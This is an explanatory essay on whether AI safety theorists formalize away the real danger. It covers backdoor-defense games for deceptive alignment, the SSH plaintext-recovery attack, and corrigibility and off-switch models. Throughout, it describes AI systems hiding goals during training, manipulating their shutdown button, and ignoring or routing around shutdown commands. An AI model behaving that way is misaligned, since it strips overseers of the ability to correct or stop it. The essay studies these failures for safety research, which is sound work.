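# The streetlight critique of tractable formalizations in AI safety theory

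## From a worry about AI to a mathematical problem

The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where searching is easiest. The name comes from a joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

The joke is at least a century old. O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced a version to the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924, in which a man who lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue hunts for it in Copley Square because the light is better there. There is also an undated Persian story about Nasreddin, the wise fool of Islamic folklore, who loses a ring in a dark room and looks for it in the yard. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the joke into the methodology of social science in 1964, as "the principle of the drunkard's search". In research it stands for working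 on the question one has the methods to answer, in place of the question one set out with. The search can be careful and the light excellent, and the keys are still in the park. (Noam Chomsky told the joke without any reproach: science looks where the light is, in his view, because it has no other choice.)

Some AI safety researchers have applied the streetlight joke to their own field. Their streetlight critique is that theorists restate problems about dangerous AI until they can solve them, and that the restated problems no longer capture the danger. Judging this critique requires some understanding of what the danger is and how theorists turn it into a mathematical problem.

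### The danger in words

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The system produces outputs, a procedure scores them, and the system changes in whatever direction raises the score. It ends up pursuing whatever happened to score well, which may differ from what anybody intended.

Suppose such a system is also good at planning. Shutdown or retraining would keep it from reaching its goal, so a good plan for reaching the goal may include preventing both. The plan may also include hiding the goal for as long as people can still correct it. This last possibility is called deceptive alignment. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works mostly on theory, describes it as a system behaving well in training in order to have the chance to behave uncooperatively later. A system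 could do all of this without malice or any other feeling if it had a wrong goal and enough competence.

In *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asks how to stop AI systems from doing things that endanger collective security even if they try to, and how to build systems that do not try. Both questions are clear enough to worry about, but hard to prove anything about. For example, two people who fully share the worry can still disagree about whether a chatbot has resisted correction if it argues against its own shutdown because a user asked it to play a part in a story.

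### Some vocabulary, by way of a commuter

Most of the theory in later sections uses terms from economics and statistics to describe goals and choices. The example of one commuter can illustrate all of these terms.

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes, such as a commuter who decides each morning between the bus and the bicycle. A *policy* is the agent's full rule for choosing, such as "cycle if there is a crowd at the bus stop, otherwise take the bus". A *reward function* gives every outcome a number, and higher is better. The commuter cares only about time, so the reward is minus the number of minutes the journey takes.

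A *prior* is a probability held before seeing the evidence, and a *posterior* is the same probability after the evidence has come in. Say the bus runs late one day in four, so the prior for "late" is 25%. A crowd gathers at the stop on 90% of late days and on 30% of punctual ones. In forty mornings that makes ten late days, nine of them with a crowd, and thirty punctual days, also nine of them with a crowd. On seeing a crowd, then, the commuter should put the chance of a late bus at nine in eighteen. Bayes' rule does the same sum in one line:

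$$P(\text{late}\mid\text{crowd})=\frac{0.25\times0.9}{0.25\times0.9+0.75\times0.3}=0.5$$

An *expected value* is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. The bus takes 20 minutes when it is on time and 50 when it is late, and the bicycle always takes 30. Before the commuter looks at the stop, the bus has an expected time of 27.5 minutes, which is shorter than the bicycle's. If the commuter sees a crowd there, the expected time rises to 35 minutes, and the bicycle becomes the better choice. So the policy above is the best one available to this commuter. When theorists write that an AI "pursues a goal", they usually mean just that it follows the policy with the highest expected reward.

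The commuter's town is a *toy model*, a deliberately unrealistic setting small enough to analyse completely. There are two ways to get to work, and punctures never happen.

*Misspecification* is an error in the assumptions built into an agent, either in its reward function or in its prior. Suppose the commuter sees a crowd at the stop on an icy morning, takes the bicycle, and crashes. The commuter calculated correctly, but the reward function counted minutes and left out injuries. Or suppose the commuter's prior gives a bus strike a probability of exactly zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence, so no evidence can raise that probability above zero. On the day of a strike, the stop is empty because everyone else has read the news and stayed away. The commuter can't infer a strike from the empty stop, and instead lowers the probability of a late bus to under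 5% and waits.

Errors in the reward are the better-known kind in AI. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) even equates the whole alignment problem with this kind of error, describing it as the gap between what people want and the stand-in that training rewards. The gap closes in a few cases. For example, when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, a sound proof checker accepts exactly the answers people want, but nobody has a checker like that for whether an AI resists correction.

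### What a formalization contains

A formalization restates an informal problem with defined objects, explicit assumptions and a checkable success condition. For the commuter, the objects are the vehicles, the crowd and the travel times. The assumptions are the probabilities and an unstated one, that nothing else can happen. The success condition is the lowest expected travel time. Anyone who rejects the answer has to say which of these is wrong.

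Theorists call a problem well posed when it is stated precisely enough for people to agree on whether a proposed answer solves it. For example, the *Call for Open Problems* (2026) from the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) requires authors to state the problem clearly, explain why it matters, list partial results and known barriers, and consider whether the conference would clearly accept a solution.

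Stating a question precisely can also show people that they have asked the wrong one. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason behind them. ARC cares about this idea because it bears on whether the behaviour of neural networks always has an explanation. Its researchers found that people either shared the intuition or did not, with little to argue over, so they wrote down a formal conjecture. Their first version claimed that whenever a circuit of logic gates outputs 1 on every input, a short hint would let a fast checker confirm that something special was going on. This version failed because many randomly built circuits give the same output on every input, which leaves no coincidence to explain, and because a checker could ignore the hint and succeed by trying a few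 random inputs. ARC revised the conjecture until it had neither flaw, as far as its researchers know. They could do this because they still had the informal idea to compare it with.

Formalizing a worry also has a practical use, because a well-posed problem can go to someone who has never thought about AI risk, such as a complexity theorist with no view on whether machines will resist shutdown. AISI sorts its research agenda by academic discipline for this reason. The first funding round of its grant programme, the Alignment Project, drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, and AISI funded 60 of the applications. AISI's theorists also suspect that formalizing some intuitive ideas in AI security could make intractable problems approachable, as the concept of entropy did in information theory.

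### One entry from AISI's list

The complexity-theory part of that agenda, AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, has an entry on backdoors. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a particular "trigger" input and normally on all others. The worry is that a system may behave well during training and evaluation, then do harm when it meets certain conditions in deployment. One of the subproblems is to find a natural class of functions that is "efficiently defendable" but not "efficiently PAC learnable", and a newcomer may not see how this relates to the worry.

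It runs through a game that Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, set up between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a probability distribution over inputs (strings of zeros and ones) and an original function $f$ from some agreed class. Each function answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
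3. The attacker picks a second function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender sees a complete description of the function and has to tell which case it is.

Christiano and colleagues spell out what each piece stands for in the worry about deception:

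| In the worry | In the game |
|---|---|
| The training data | The distribution over inputs |
| A fully cooperative model | The original function $f$ |
| A deceptively aligned model | The backdoored function $f^*$ |
| A situation in which it stops cooperating | The trigger $x^*$ |

The assumptions are the rules of the game, and the most important is that the trigger is chosen at random, after the attacker has committed to $f$ and before the attacker chooses $f^*$. The success condition is defendability. A class is defendable if some detection method wins with high probability against every possible attacker. It is efficiently defendable if the method also runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a fast algorithm can look at random examples of the inputs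 and outputs of a function in the class and, with high probability, produce a close copy of it.

A solution to AISI's subproblem is a natural class of functions together with two proofs, one that a fast defence exists and one that fast learning is impossible. Only the word "natural" is imprecise, and it is needed because Christiano and colleagues had already built artificial classes that meet the other requirements, with some technical caveats. They also name a candidate that removes most of the imprecision, a class of shallow Boolean circuits already known to be hard to learn if a certain cryptographic problem is hard. A proof that this class has a fast defence, or that it has none, would settle the question, and other theorists could check it.

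This is a good formalization by most standards, and ARC is unusually open about where it differs from the original worry. An attacker who could choose the trigger freely would always win, so the formalization has to restrict the attacker somehow. In real deception, a deceptive model differs from an honest one in its internal reasoning about whether it is still in training. ARC found this hard to formalize and used the random trigger as "a much simpler proxy".

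The results depend on the proxy. Christiano and colleagues show that a defender with unlimited computing power can succeed whenever $\varepsilon$ is small enough relative to the complexity of the class. The defender trains several fresh models on random samples of the suspect function's behaviour and has them vote on the input. If the two functions differ on one input in a million, a thousand samples will include such an input at most about one time in a thousand, so the fresh models learn the honest behaviour and expose the trigger. But a deceptive system's trigger is not chosen at random, and training a new model may well reproduce the deception, since training produced it in the first place. ARC itself says the method seems to exploit the flaw in the analogy.

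The same paper has another defence that may carry over better. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions, the defender checks how long the chain was for the given input, because a change that affects very few inputs has to sit at the end of a long chain. This defence examines how the function reached its answer and needs no retraining. Christiano and colleagues think defences of this type are more promising for deception, though they admit they have few examples.

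Sometimes the mathematical problem is much further from the worry. In 2026 ARC launched a contest that it motivates with the question "Are there unusual situations in which the system would undermine human control?" Contestants estimate the average output of a small neural network with random weights, as accurately as possible on a fixed computing budget. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so the question about human control does not apply to it. ARC is betting that methods for random networks can be extended, one training step at a time, to trained ones. The random networks are the streetlight in this case. AIcrowd, the platform that hosts the contest, describes them as "a tractable setting".

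An omission does not prove that the real problem lies elsewhere, since every formalization leaves things out, including the commuter's. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that solving narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions does not establish a general guarantee. That is true whether the restriction hardly matters or removes the whole danger, so some other test is needed to tell whether a theorem still addresses the worry that prompted it.

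## What the critique claims and how a formal statement can omit the danger

The streetlight critique began as a complaint about AI safety research in general, including mathematical theory. Three people made the best-known versions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made his critique in June 2022, as item 38 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. The list gives 43 numbered points on why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work, to kill everyone. He wrote that almost everyone in the field is there to work on "problems on which they can appear to succeed", because such work brings papers and funding, and harder work would bring failure. He added that the field could not recognise real progress if it happened, so a billion dollars of new money would buy mostly noise. He names no paper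 and gives no example in that item. He comes closer to an example in an earlier one, where he complains that graphs of where a neural network directs its attention are interesting to look at but don't help in finding out whether the network was planning to kill anybody.

Later that year, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made the critique case by case in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He wrote short dialogues, most of them imaginary, with the people behind a dozen or so research plans, and checked whether each plan addressed one difficulty, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to carry over to a very wide range of new situations, but whatever made it behave well in training will not. He cites humans as a precedent, because evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet humans invented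 birth control once they were clever enough.

Soares counted about four approaches that attack this difficulty, or might if they went very well, and at least nine that assume it away or hope to avoid it. Three of the nine openly try to go around the problem, through splitting AI into narrow services, political agreement among developers, or "superbabies", meaning genetically enhanced children who might do better than we have. Because these three openly take another route, they are not examples of searching under the streetlight. Two more amount to hoping that the problem turns out to be easy. Soares accuses the other four of taking a solution for granted. He also warned that he had probably misrepresented people, had shown drafts to only a few of them, and was not trying to give full arguments.

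Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, made "streetlighting" the common name for this practice. He opened with the drunk man looking for his keys and asserted that most AI safety researchers also search where the light is, mainly because those who pick easy problems get results and stay in the field. He took the assertion itself as given, writing that a proper defence would run to hundreds of pages that nobody will ever write, and referred readers to Soares's survey and an earlier series of his own. The three statements are therefore less independent than they look, and much of the detailed argument rests on Soares's quick sketches.

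None of the three singled out mathematical theory for criticism, and two were fairly lenient toward it. Soares exempts some researchers from his criticism, including the theorists Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, whom MIRI supported. Wentworth cites the attendees of ILIAD, a theory conference, as an example of people who make progress on hard problems. Anyone who applies the critique to formalizations therefore has to supply part of the argument.

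### The argument in four premises

Applied to a formalization, the critique goes like this:

1. The danger has a feature that makes it hard.
2. The formalization leaves that feature out.
3. The formalization's solution fails when somebody puts the feature back.
4. Researchers chose the formalization because they could solve it.

Conclusion: solving it is little progress on the danger.

ARC's backdoor game fits much of this list. Its random trigger leaves out a deceptive AI's reasoning about whether it is still in training, and the defence that lets fresh models vote may well fail once that reasoning is included. ARC's reasons for using a random trigger are harder to classify. It was simpler, but the game also needed some restriction on the attacker, or there would have been nothing to study. Wentworth lists "without the assumption the problem is impossible" among the excuses of researchers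 who flinch from a hard problem, though the claim is sometimes true.

Two of the premises, that a formalization leaves a feature out and that its solution then breaks, concern a single theorem. Anyone can investigate them by reading the assumptions and attacking the solution, without knowing who wrote it or why. The premise about what makes the danger hard bears on every theorem about that danger, so if Soares is wrong about the sharp left turn, most of his survey loses its support.

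The claim about researchers' reasons concerns a whole field, and one paper is hardly evidence for it, since any completed proof is of something that could be proved. The more interesting claim is that there is a pattern in which researchers work on the statements of a danger that leave out the hard feature, even though there are many other ways to state it.

If a theorem's solution fails once the hard feature is restored, it does not solve the danger, whatever the researchers' reasons for choosing the problem. Those reasons do help predict what later work will omit. If omissions are accidents, different researchers should leave out different things and catch one another's mistakes. If researchers choose problems because they are easy, later formalizations will probably omit the same thing. Yudkowsky's remark about the billion dollars holds only if this last prediction is correct.

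A model can also omit something without failing. The commuter's model from the previous section leaves out punctures. Suppose a puncture adds 20 minutes to the ride. When there is a crowd at the stop, the bus takes 35 minutes on average, and the bicycle takes 30 minutes plus 20 times the probability of a puncture. The bicycle remains the better choice unless more than one ride in four has a puncture. The objection that the model omits punctures is therefore correct, but it is not yet an argument against the policy.

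### Three ways to lose the difficulty

Yudkowsky has long defended studying imaginary agents with unlimited computing power. He has also described two ways this goes wrong, one of which is simplifying away the part that was confusing.

Suppose an AI can build a successor, and its makers want the successor to keep the original goal, and the successor's successor as well. A theorist could propose an agent that simulates each candidate exactly, works out everything it would ever do, and builds it only if the results are good. With unlimited computing power this works. But an agent has to be larger than anything it simulates in full. If $s_n$ is the size of the $n$-th agent in the line, then

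$$s_1 > s_2 > s_3 > \dots$$

and the family shrinks with every generation. The worry was about AIs that build more capable AIs. It is hard because the builder has to trust something whose individual actions it cannot foresee, and exact simulation removes the need for trust.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to write down exactly what the simplification removed and require the next version to include it. Here, the agent must approve its successor by reasoning about it in general terms, without computing each of its actions. One candidate agent proves theorems about its successor in formal logic, searching through possible proofs for as long as it takes. No real computer could run this agent either. But when Yudkowsky wrote about it, nobody knew how to make it work even in theory, and he took that as a sign that some of the original difficulty remained.

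The other mistake he describes is to keep the difficulty and give it a letter. Theorists have a complete mathematical description of an agent that maximizes reward with unlimited computing power, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI. This agent sits behind a perfect barrier. Observations come in, actions go out, and nothing the agent does can touch its own machinery. A real AI runs on hardware that it could damage, and in Yudkowsky's example it might drop an anvil on its own head. A theorist who wants to allow for anvils could write the value of an action $a$ as

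$$V(a)=\mathbb{E}[\text{reward from the effects of } a \text{ on everything else}]+R(a)$$

where $R(a)$ stands for the expected value of every effect that $a$ has on the agent's own hardware and processing. Nothing is missing from this formula, but nobody has explained how to compute $R(a)$. Being switched off is an effect on the agent's own hardware. So the value that the agent places on staying switched on, which is what the worry about shutdown was about in the first place, is somewhere inside $R$.

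A decent test for this mistake is to try to write the program. A philosopher might say that a chess computer should play the move with the greatest ideal goodness, and call this quantity $G$. A programmer could write the parts that display the board and read the opponent's moves, using random numbers for $G$ in the meantime. Eventually only the part that computes $G$ would be left, and it would turn out that nobody ever knew what $G$ was. Yudkowsky thinks people can learn to notice this much earlier, at a whiteboard, by trying to write the program in outline. The outline may require a computer larger than the universe, as long as it defines every quantity it uses.

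A theorist can also leave out the difficulty by assuming something that the danger makes doubtful. Soares describes eliciting latent knowledge, a research programme that began at ARC, as "assuming its way out from under the hard problem". Under this plan, researchers would train a second system alongside the AI to report what the AI knows, including whether it has begun to contemplate deception, and would use the reports to train the deception away.

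Soares replies that this works if the AI gains its abilities gradually, through training, at a pace the reporter can follow. Much of what humans can do came from culture, long after our genes had stopped changing much. If an AI's abilities also arrive quickly and from a source other than training, more training may not correct them fast enough, and the reporter may be unable to read the AI's new concepts. If the reporter does keep up, it is itself a very capable AI, and somebody has to make sure that it is honest.

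In a mathematical paper, an assumption like this is usually explicit, in a sentence that starts with "suppose". The theorem that follows can be true even if the supposition is false. For example, one researcher commented under Soares's survey that he had constructed an agent which provably won't try to kill everyone if a certain parameter is high enough. The proof uses a "realizability assumption", which means that the true description of the world is among those the agent considers possible. The commuter who gives a bus strike a probability of zero violates this assumption on the day of the strike. The assumption also removes the danger if the dangerous AIs are the ones that are wrong in this way, and checking the proof can't show whether they are. Soares's complaint about the reporting system likewise depends on a view of what dangerous AIs will be like. Someone who expects AI abilities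 to grow gradually will find the system's assumption reasonable and will think that Soares has the danger wrong.

Yudkowsky's warning sign for both mistakes is that the paper was too easy to write. This fits his examples well, since the agent that simulates its successor takes a paragraph to write and the letter $R$ takes a line. The sign is less useful for catching a convenient assumption, because a proof that starts from one can still be long, original and difficult.

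### Other complaints about a model

The streetlight critique is that a model leaves out the hard part of the problem, which is a different complaint from saying that the model is unrealistic. The agent that searches through endless proofs is extremely unrealistic, yet it kept part of the difficulty. Experiments on real networks can still miss it. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who discussed their work with Soares for his survey, were working with image classifiers. Each face in their training images had a word on it that matched the expression. When the classifier was later shown a smiling face with "SAD" written across it, it was supposed to notice that its labels could have referred to either the expression or the word, and to ask a person which was meant. Soares thought this was well worth having but had little to do with his problem, which is how to get a very capable AI to pursue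 any chosen goal in the first place. He may be wrong about that, but his objection does not depend on how realistic the images are.

Overclaiming is a fault in how a paper describes its theorem, so an author can fix it by editing the description without changing the theorem. ARC did not overclaim about its backdoor game, since it described the random trigger as a proxy and explained where the analogy fails. Those caveats do not change how much of the danger the formal game omits.

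Someone making the streetlight critique accepts every step of a theorem's proof. This differs from finding a step that does not follow, which means the theorem must be repaired or abandoned.

### A proof about SSH

Cryptography has a well-documented case of a theorem that did not cover the danger it was meant to address. It concerns Secure Shell (SSH), a standard way to log in to a remote computer. SSH splits traffic into packets, encrypts them so that an eavesdropper cannot read them, and attaches a tag to each one so that the receiver can detect tampering.

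Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002), in *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, showed that this encryption was insecure by the standards of theory, proposed several small changes, and proved the changed versions secure. Their definition of security is a game, as in ARC's paper. The attacker submits pairs of messages, and the system encrypts either all the left messages or all the right ones. The attacker can also send in encrypted messages of their own and see how the receiver responds, within rules that stop them from asking for the answer. The encryption is secure if no feasible attacker can guess left or right noticeably better than a coin toss.

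In 2009, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, attacked the protocol through something that this game does not contain. Every SSH packet begins with a number that gives the packet's length, and SSH encrypts this number along with the rest. The receiver has to decrypt it straight away, because otherwise it would not know how much data to wait for before checking the tag. The basic attack has four steps:

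1. The attacker copies an encrypted block from the traffic and sends it to the server as the start of a new packet.
2. The server decrypts the block and treats its first 32 bits as the length of the packet.
3. The attacker sends random data, one block at a time. When the server has as much as it expects, it checks the tag, finds an error and disconnects.
4. The attacker counts how much data this took. The count gives away the length, and with it 32 bits of the decrypted block.

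These are not yet 32 bits of the original message, because the block has moved. In the encryption mode that SSH most commonly used, the receiver recovers a block of text $p_i$ by decrypting the block $c_i$ and combining the result with the previous encrypted block $c_{i-1}$:

$$p_i=c_{i-1}\oplus D(c_i)$$

Here $D$ is the decryption of a single block, and $\oplus$ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. At the start of the new packet, the same block follows some other encrypted block $c'$, so the server computes $p'=c'\oplus D(c_i)$. Putting the two together gives

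$$p_i=p'\oplus c'\oplus c_{i-1}$$

The attacker saw $c'$ and $c_{i-1}$ on the network and has just learned the first 32 bits of $p'$. From these, the attacker can compute the first 32 bits of the original text.

In practice the attack rarely worked. OpenSSH, the dominant implementation, rejected implausible lengths at once, which cut the chance of recovering 32 bits to about one in 262,000 ($2^{-18}$). The chance of recovering 14 bits was better, at about one in 16,000. Each attempt ended the connection. Against an unmodified server, Albrecht and his co-authors recovered 14 bits several times but never recovered 32.

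One of the variants that Bellare and colleagues had proved secure fared worse. It begins each packet with a fresh random block, which is sent unencrypted. Albrecht and colleagues argued that if somebody added this variant to OpenSSH in the obvious way, an attacker could win the security game every time. The attacker submits two messages, one whose second block starts with a zero and one whose second block starts with a permissible packet length. The attacker then sends the encrypted version of that block back to the server as the start of a new packet. If the server disconnects immediately, the block contained the zero, and if it waits for more data, the block contained the length. The proof had ruled out attackers who could tell two messages apart like this, but only in a model where packets arrive whole.

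That model omits the packet length. The receiver gets each encrypted message in one piece, and every failure produces the same error. The model simplifies the difficulty away, but Yudkowsky's warning sign would probably not have revealed this, because the paper introduced new definitions of privacy and integrity and proved several schemes secure under them. The critics did not claim to have found a faulty step in the proof.

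There was some overclaiming elsewhere. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Transport Layer Encryption Modes* (2006), a standard from the IETF, which maintains many of the internet's protocols, credits Bellare and colleagues with a modified SSH that "provably preserves privacy and integrity" against several kinds of attack, but the sentence does not mention a model. More careful wording would have made the claim true but left the modified SSH just as breakable.

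Bellare and colleagues had proved three other variants secure in the same model, which left out the packet length, and all three resisted the new attacks. The omission hid a weakness in one of the four schemes, but nobody could have told which one from the proofs. Paterson and Watson (2010) pointed out in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* that the old analysis gave no guarantee against such attacks, even for a variant that withstood them. They revised the model so that data arrives in pieces, which the receiver stores until it has a full packet, as determined by the decrypted length. They then proved one of the three surviving variants secure in the revised model.

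The cryptographer Alexandra Boldyreva, Paterson and others generalized the model in 2012. In *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (2016), Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues corrected and extended it again, then used it to prove several newer kinds of SSH encryption secure. They also found that OpenSSH's patch against the 2009 attack stopped the attacker from counting blocks, but the attacker could still learn something from how long the server took to respond.

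The first three premises fit the old proof and the variant that broke. An attacker on a real network can send a server small pieces of data and watch how it responds. The model left out this ability, and the variant proven secure failed once the ability was included. It is much less clear that Bellare and colleagues chose their model because they could solve it.

They had made the model more like SSH by extending the usual security game to cover the running count of packets that SSH keeps, and by modelling how it drops a connection after an error. According to the 2016 paper, delivery in pieces was missing from "all models of symmetric encryption up to that time", so the omission was standard in the field. That may be slightly too sweeping, since the 2009 paper mentions research going back to 2002 on attackers who work block by block, though none of it considered what errors reveal. The missing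 feature also turned out to be tractable. Paterson and Watson had a new model and a new proof the year after the attack appeared. If people drop a feature to make a problem solvable, restoring it should make the problem much harder, but here it apparently did not.

An ordinary blind spot explains this case at least as well as a preference for tractable problems. Cryptographers may have chosen long ago to model whole messages because they are easier to reason about, but Albrecht and his co-authors, who had good reason to criticize the old models harshly, wrote only of a gap between theory and practice. A theorem can therefore miss the danger completely even if nobody chose its assumptions for their tractability.

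Cryptographers could find this out because they could attack a running server, lose the connection and try again. In MIRI's list, Yudkowsky argues that AI safety researchers will not be able to do this for the worst failures. He thinks some problems will first appear in systems that are already too capable to test safely, and that the first serious failure may leave no chance to try again. For dangers of that kind, critics of a theorem cannot wait for a demonstration, but they can still put the missing feature back into the mathematics and check whether the solution works.

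## Preference learning: the off-switch game and the assumption of a correct prior

The off-switch game, played between a human and a robot, formalizes the danger that an AI system with a mistake in its goals will not let people switch it off. The game was introduced with a proof that the robot will leave its off switch alone. Theorists have since disputed which robots the proof covers, and they have spent almost ten years adding features that the original game left out.

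### What a system with a wrong goal should still do

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave the danger its standard formulation. Soares and Yudkowsky, who both helped to pose this hard problem, later accused the field of avoiding hard problems.

Preference-learning approaches start from the problem that an agent with the wrong goal has a reason to resist shutdown and retraining. It has that reason even if it learns that its programmers meant something else, because it still ranks its options by the goal it has.

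Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with correction anyway. It must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help with them. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it and any new systems it builds.

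They then reduced the problem to a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. A solution is a reward function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
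5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

None of the reward functions they tried meets all five conditions. The one they studied most closely compensates the agent for shutdown by giving it the reward it would have expected with the button unpressed. Suppose the agent is about to receive 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the compensation would rise to 10, and the agent would expect 10 however the coin lands. It therefore builds the arm, which violates the third condition. The scheme also violates the fourth, because the agent will not give up any reward to keep the machines it builds obedient.

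Soares and colleagues briefly considered an agent that is uncertain about its goal, and rejected that too. In their example, programmers tell an AI to maximize everyone's internal satisfaction, and expect to correct any alarming behaviour by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The AI doesn't know what satisfies people and still has to learn, for example, whether opiates work better than stimulants. But it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people. The programmers' mistake is in the rule by which the AI learns its goal, and the AI can't correct that mistake by learning more under the same rule.

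### Why an uncertain robot defers

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) still bases its solution on uncertainty. The game is a simple assistance game, a model in which an AI maximizes a human's reward while uncertain what that reward is. (An older name for assistance games is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, because the AI has to infer the reward from what the human does.) The robot is considering one action and has three options: it can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off; or defer, proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or press the off switch.

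Let $U$ be what the action is worth to the human. The human knows this number, and the robot has only a prior over it. Acting gives both of them $U$, and switching off gives both of them 0. A rational human allows the action if $U$ is positive and presses the switch if it is negative, so deferring gives $\max(U,0)$, the larger of $U$ and 0. On average this is never worse than the best the robot can do alone:

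$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

Deferring is at least as good as acting or switching off because $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as both $U$ and 0, whatever the value of $U$. Averaging preserves this order, so $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$ is at least the larger of $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and 0. Deferring is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to a positive $U$ and some to a negative one, since acting would then sometimes do harm that the human would have stopped, and switching off would sometimes forgo a benefit that the human would have allowed.

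A robot can take an action that is worth +4 with probability 0.75 and −8 with probability 0.25. Acting is worth $0.75\times4-0.25\times8=1$, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers by leaving its off switch alone, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth $0.75\times4=3$. That is 2 more than acting without deferring, even with no bonus for obedience.

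The robot gains from waiting because the human knows something about $U$. If lightning triggered the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing about $U$ from it, and waiting would never beat the best it could do alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to the 2015 results, where the agent was at best indifferent to its shutdown button.

Real people make mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, deferring is worth $0.75\times0.9\times4-0.25\times0.1\times8=2.5$, which is still more than 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also worked out a version in which the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the human errs more often when less is at stake. The advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option is then

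$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$, and its slope $\pi'$ measures how much more readily the human allows better actions. $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. A very uncertain robot has a large $\sigma^2$, so it defers even to a fairly unreliable human, while a nearly certain robot does not. Not deferring is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

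All these calculations use the robot's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the robot gives +4 a probability of 0.99 when the correct figure is 0.75. These are the values by the robot's own estimate:

| Robot's probability of +4 | Human's error rate | Acting | Deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0% | 1 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 10% | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 0% | 3.88 | 3.96 |
| 0.99 | 10% | 3.88 | 3.56 |

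The overconfident robot still defers to a human who never errs, but it bypasses a human who errs 10% of the time. The human then gets an average payoff of 1, instead of the 2.5 that deferring would have brought. At that error rate, the robot defers only if it assigns +4 a probability below 18/19, or about 0.947. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that an overconfident agent would be difficult to correct, and left the effects of misspecification to future work.

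### A sign error in the reward

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), funded by MIRI, examined misspecification soon afterwards. In its example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth $2-52\theta$. Here $\theta$ describes the human's preferences and is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows $\theta$ and can give the robot orders, from which the robot learns about $\theta$. But in 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates the risky option's value as $2+52\theta$.

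The faulty robot is just as uncertain about $\theta$ as a working one, but the uncertainty is useless because the robot believes the risky option is worth either 2 or 54, and both are better than 1. It gives zero probability to the risky option being the worse one, so no order from the human can convince it otherwise. In half of the faulty cases, or 5% of all cases, the human loses 50, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. The human can never get more than 2 in the other 95%, which adds at most 1.9, so the expected value is negative whatever the human does.

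Carey then added a shutdown command that takes effect before the loss. If the robot can decide whether to obey, a faulty robot ignores the command and the outcome is no better. If the programmers hard-code obedience, the human can order the safe option first and shutdown second. A working robot takes the safe option and earns 1, while a faulty one starts on the risky path and the human shuts it down for a payoff of 0. The expected value is $0.9\times1+0.1\times0=0.9$.

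That result holds only if the robot cannot avoid the point where the command works. When Carey gave it a detour, the faulty robot took it and the loss of 50 returned. A large reward for shutting down made the working robots shut down too, so nobody benefited. He also tried compensating the robot for shutdown, as in the 2015 paper. This worked if taking the detour slightly reduced the robot's reward, but failed if the detour slightly increased it, for example because the robot could reuse parts of the shutdown mechanism.

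Carey chose both the size of the loss and the 10%. With a loss of 20 instead of 50, the faulty cases would subtract only 1, and the human could come out ahead even without a button. His examples therefore don't show how often an assistance game would go wrong in practice, but they do show that a robot can follow the whole approach, including the uncertainty, and still ignore a shutdown command.

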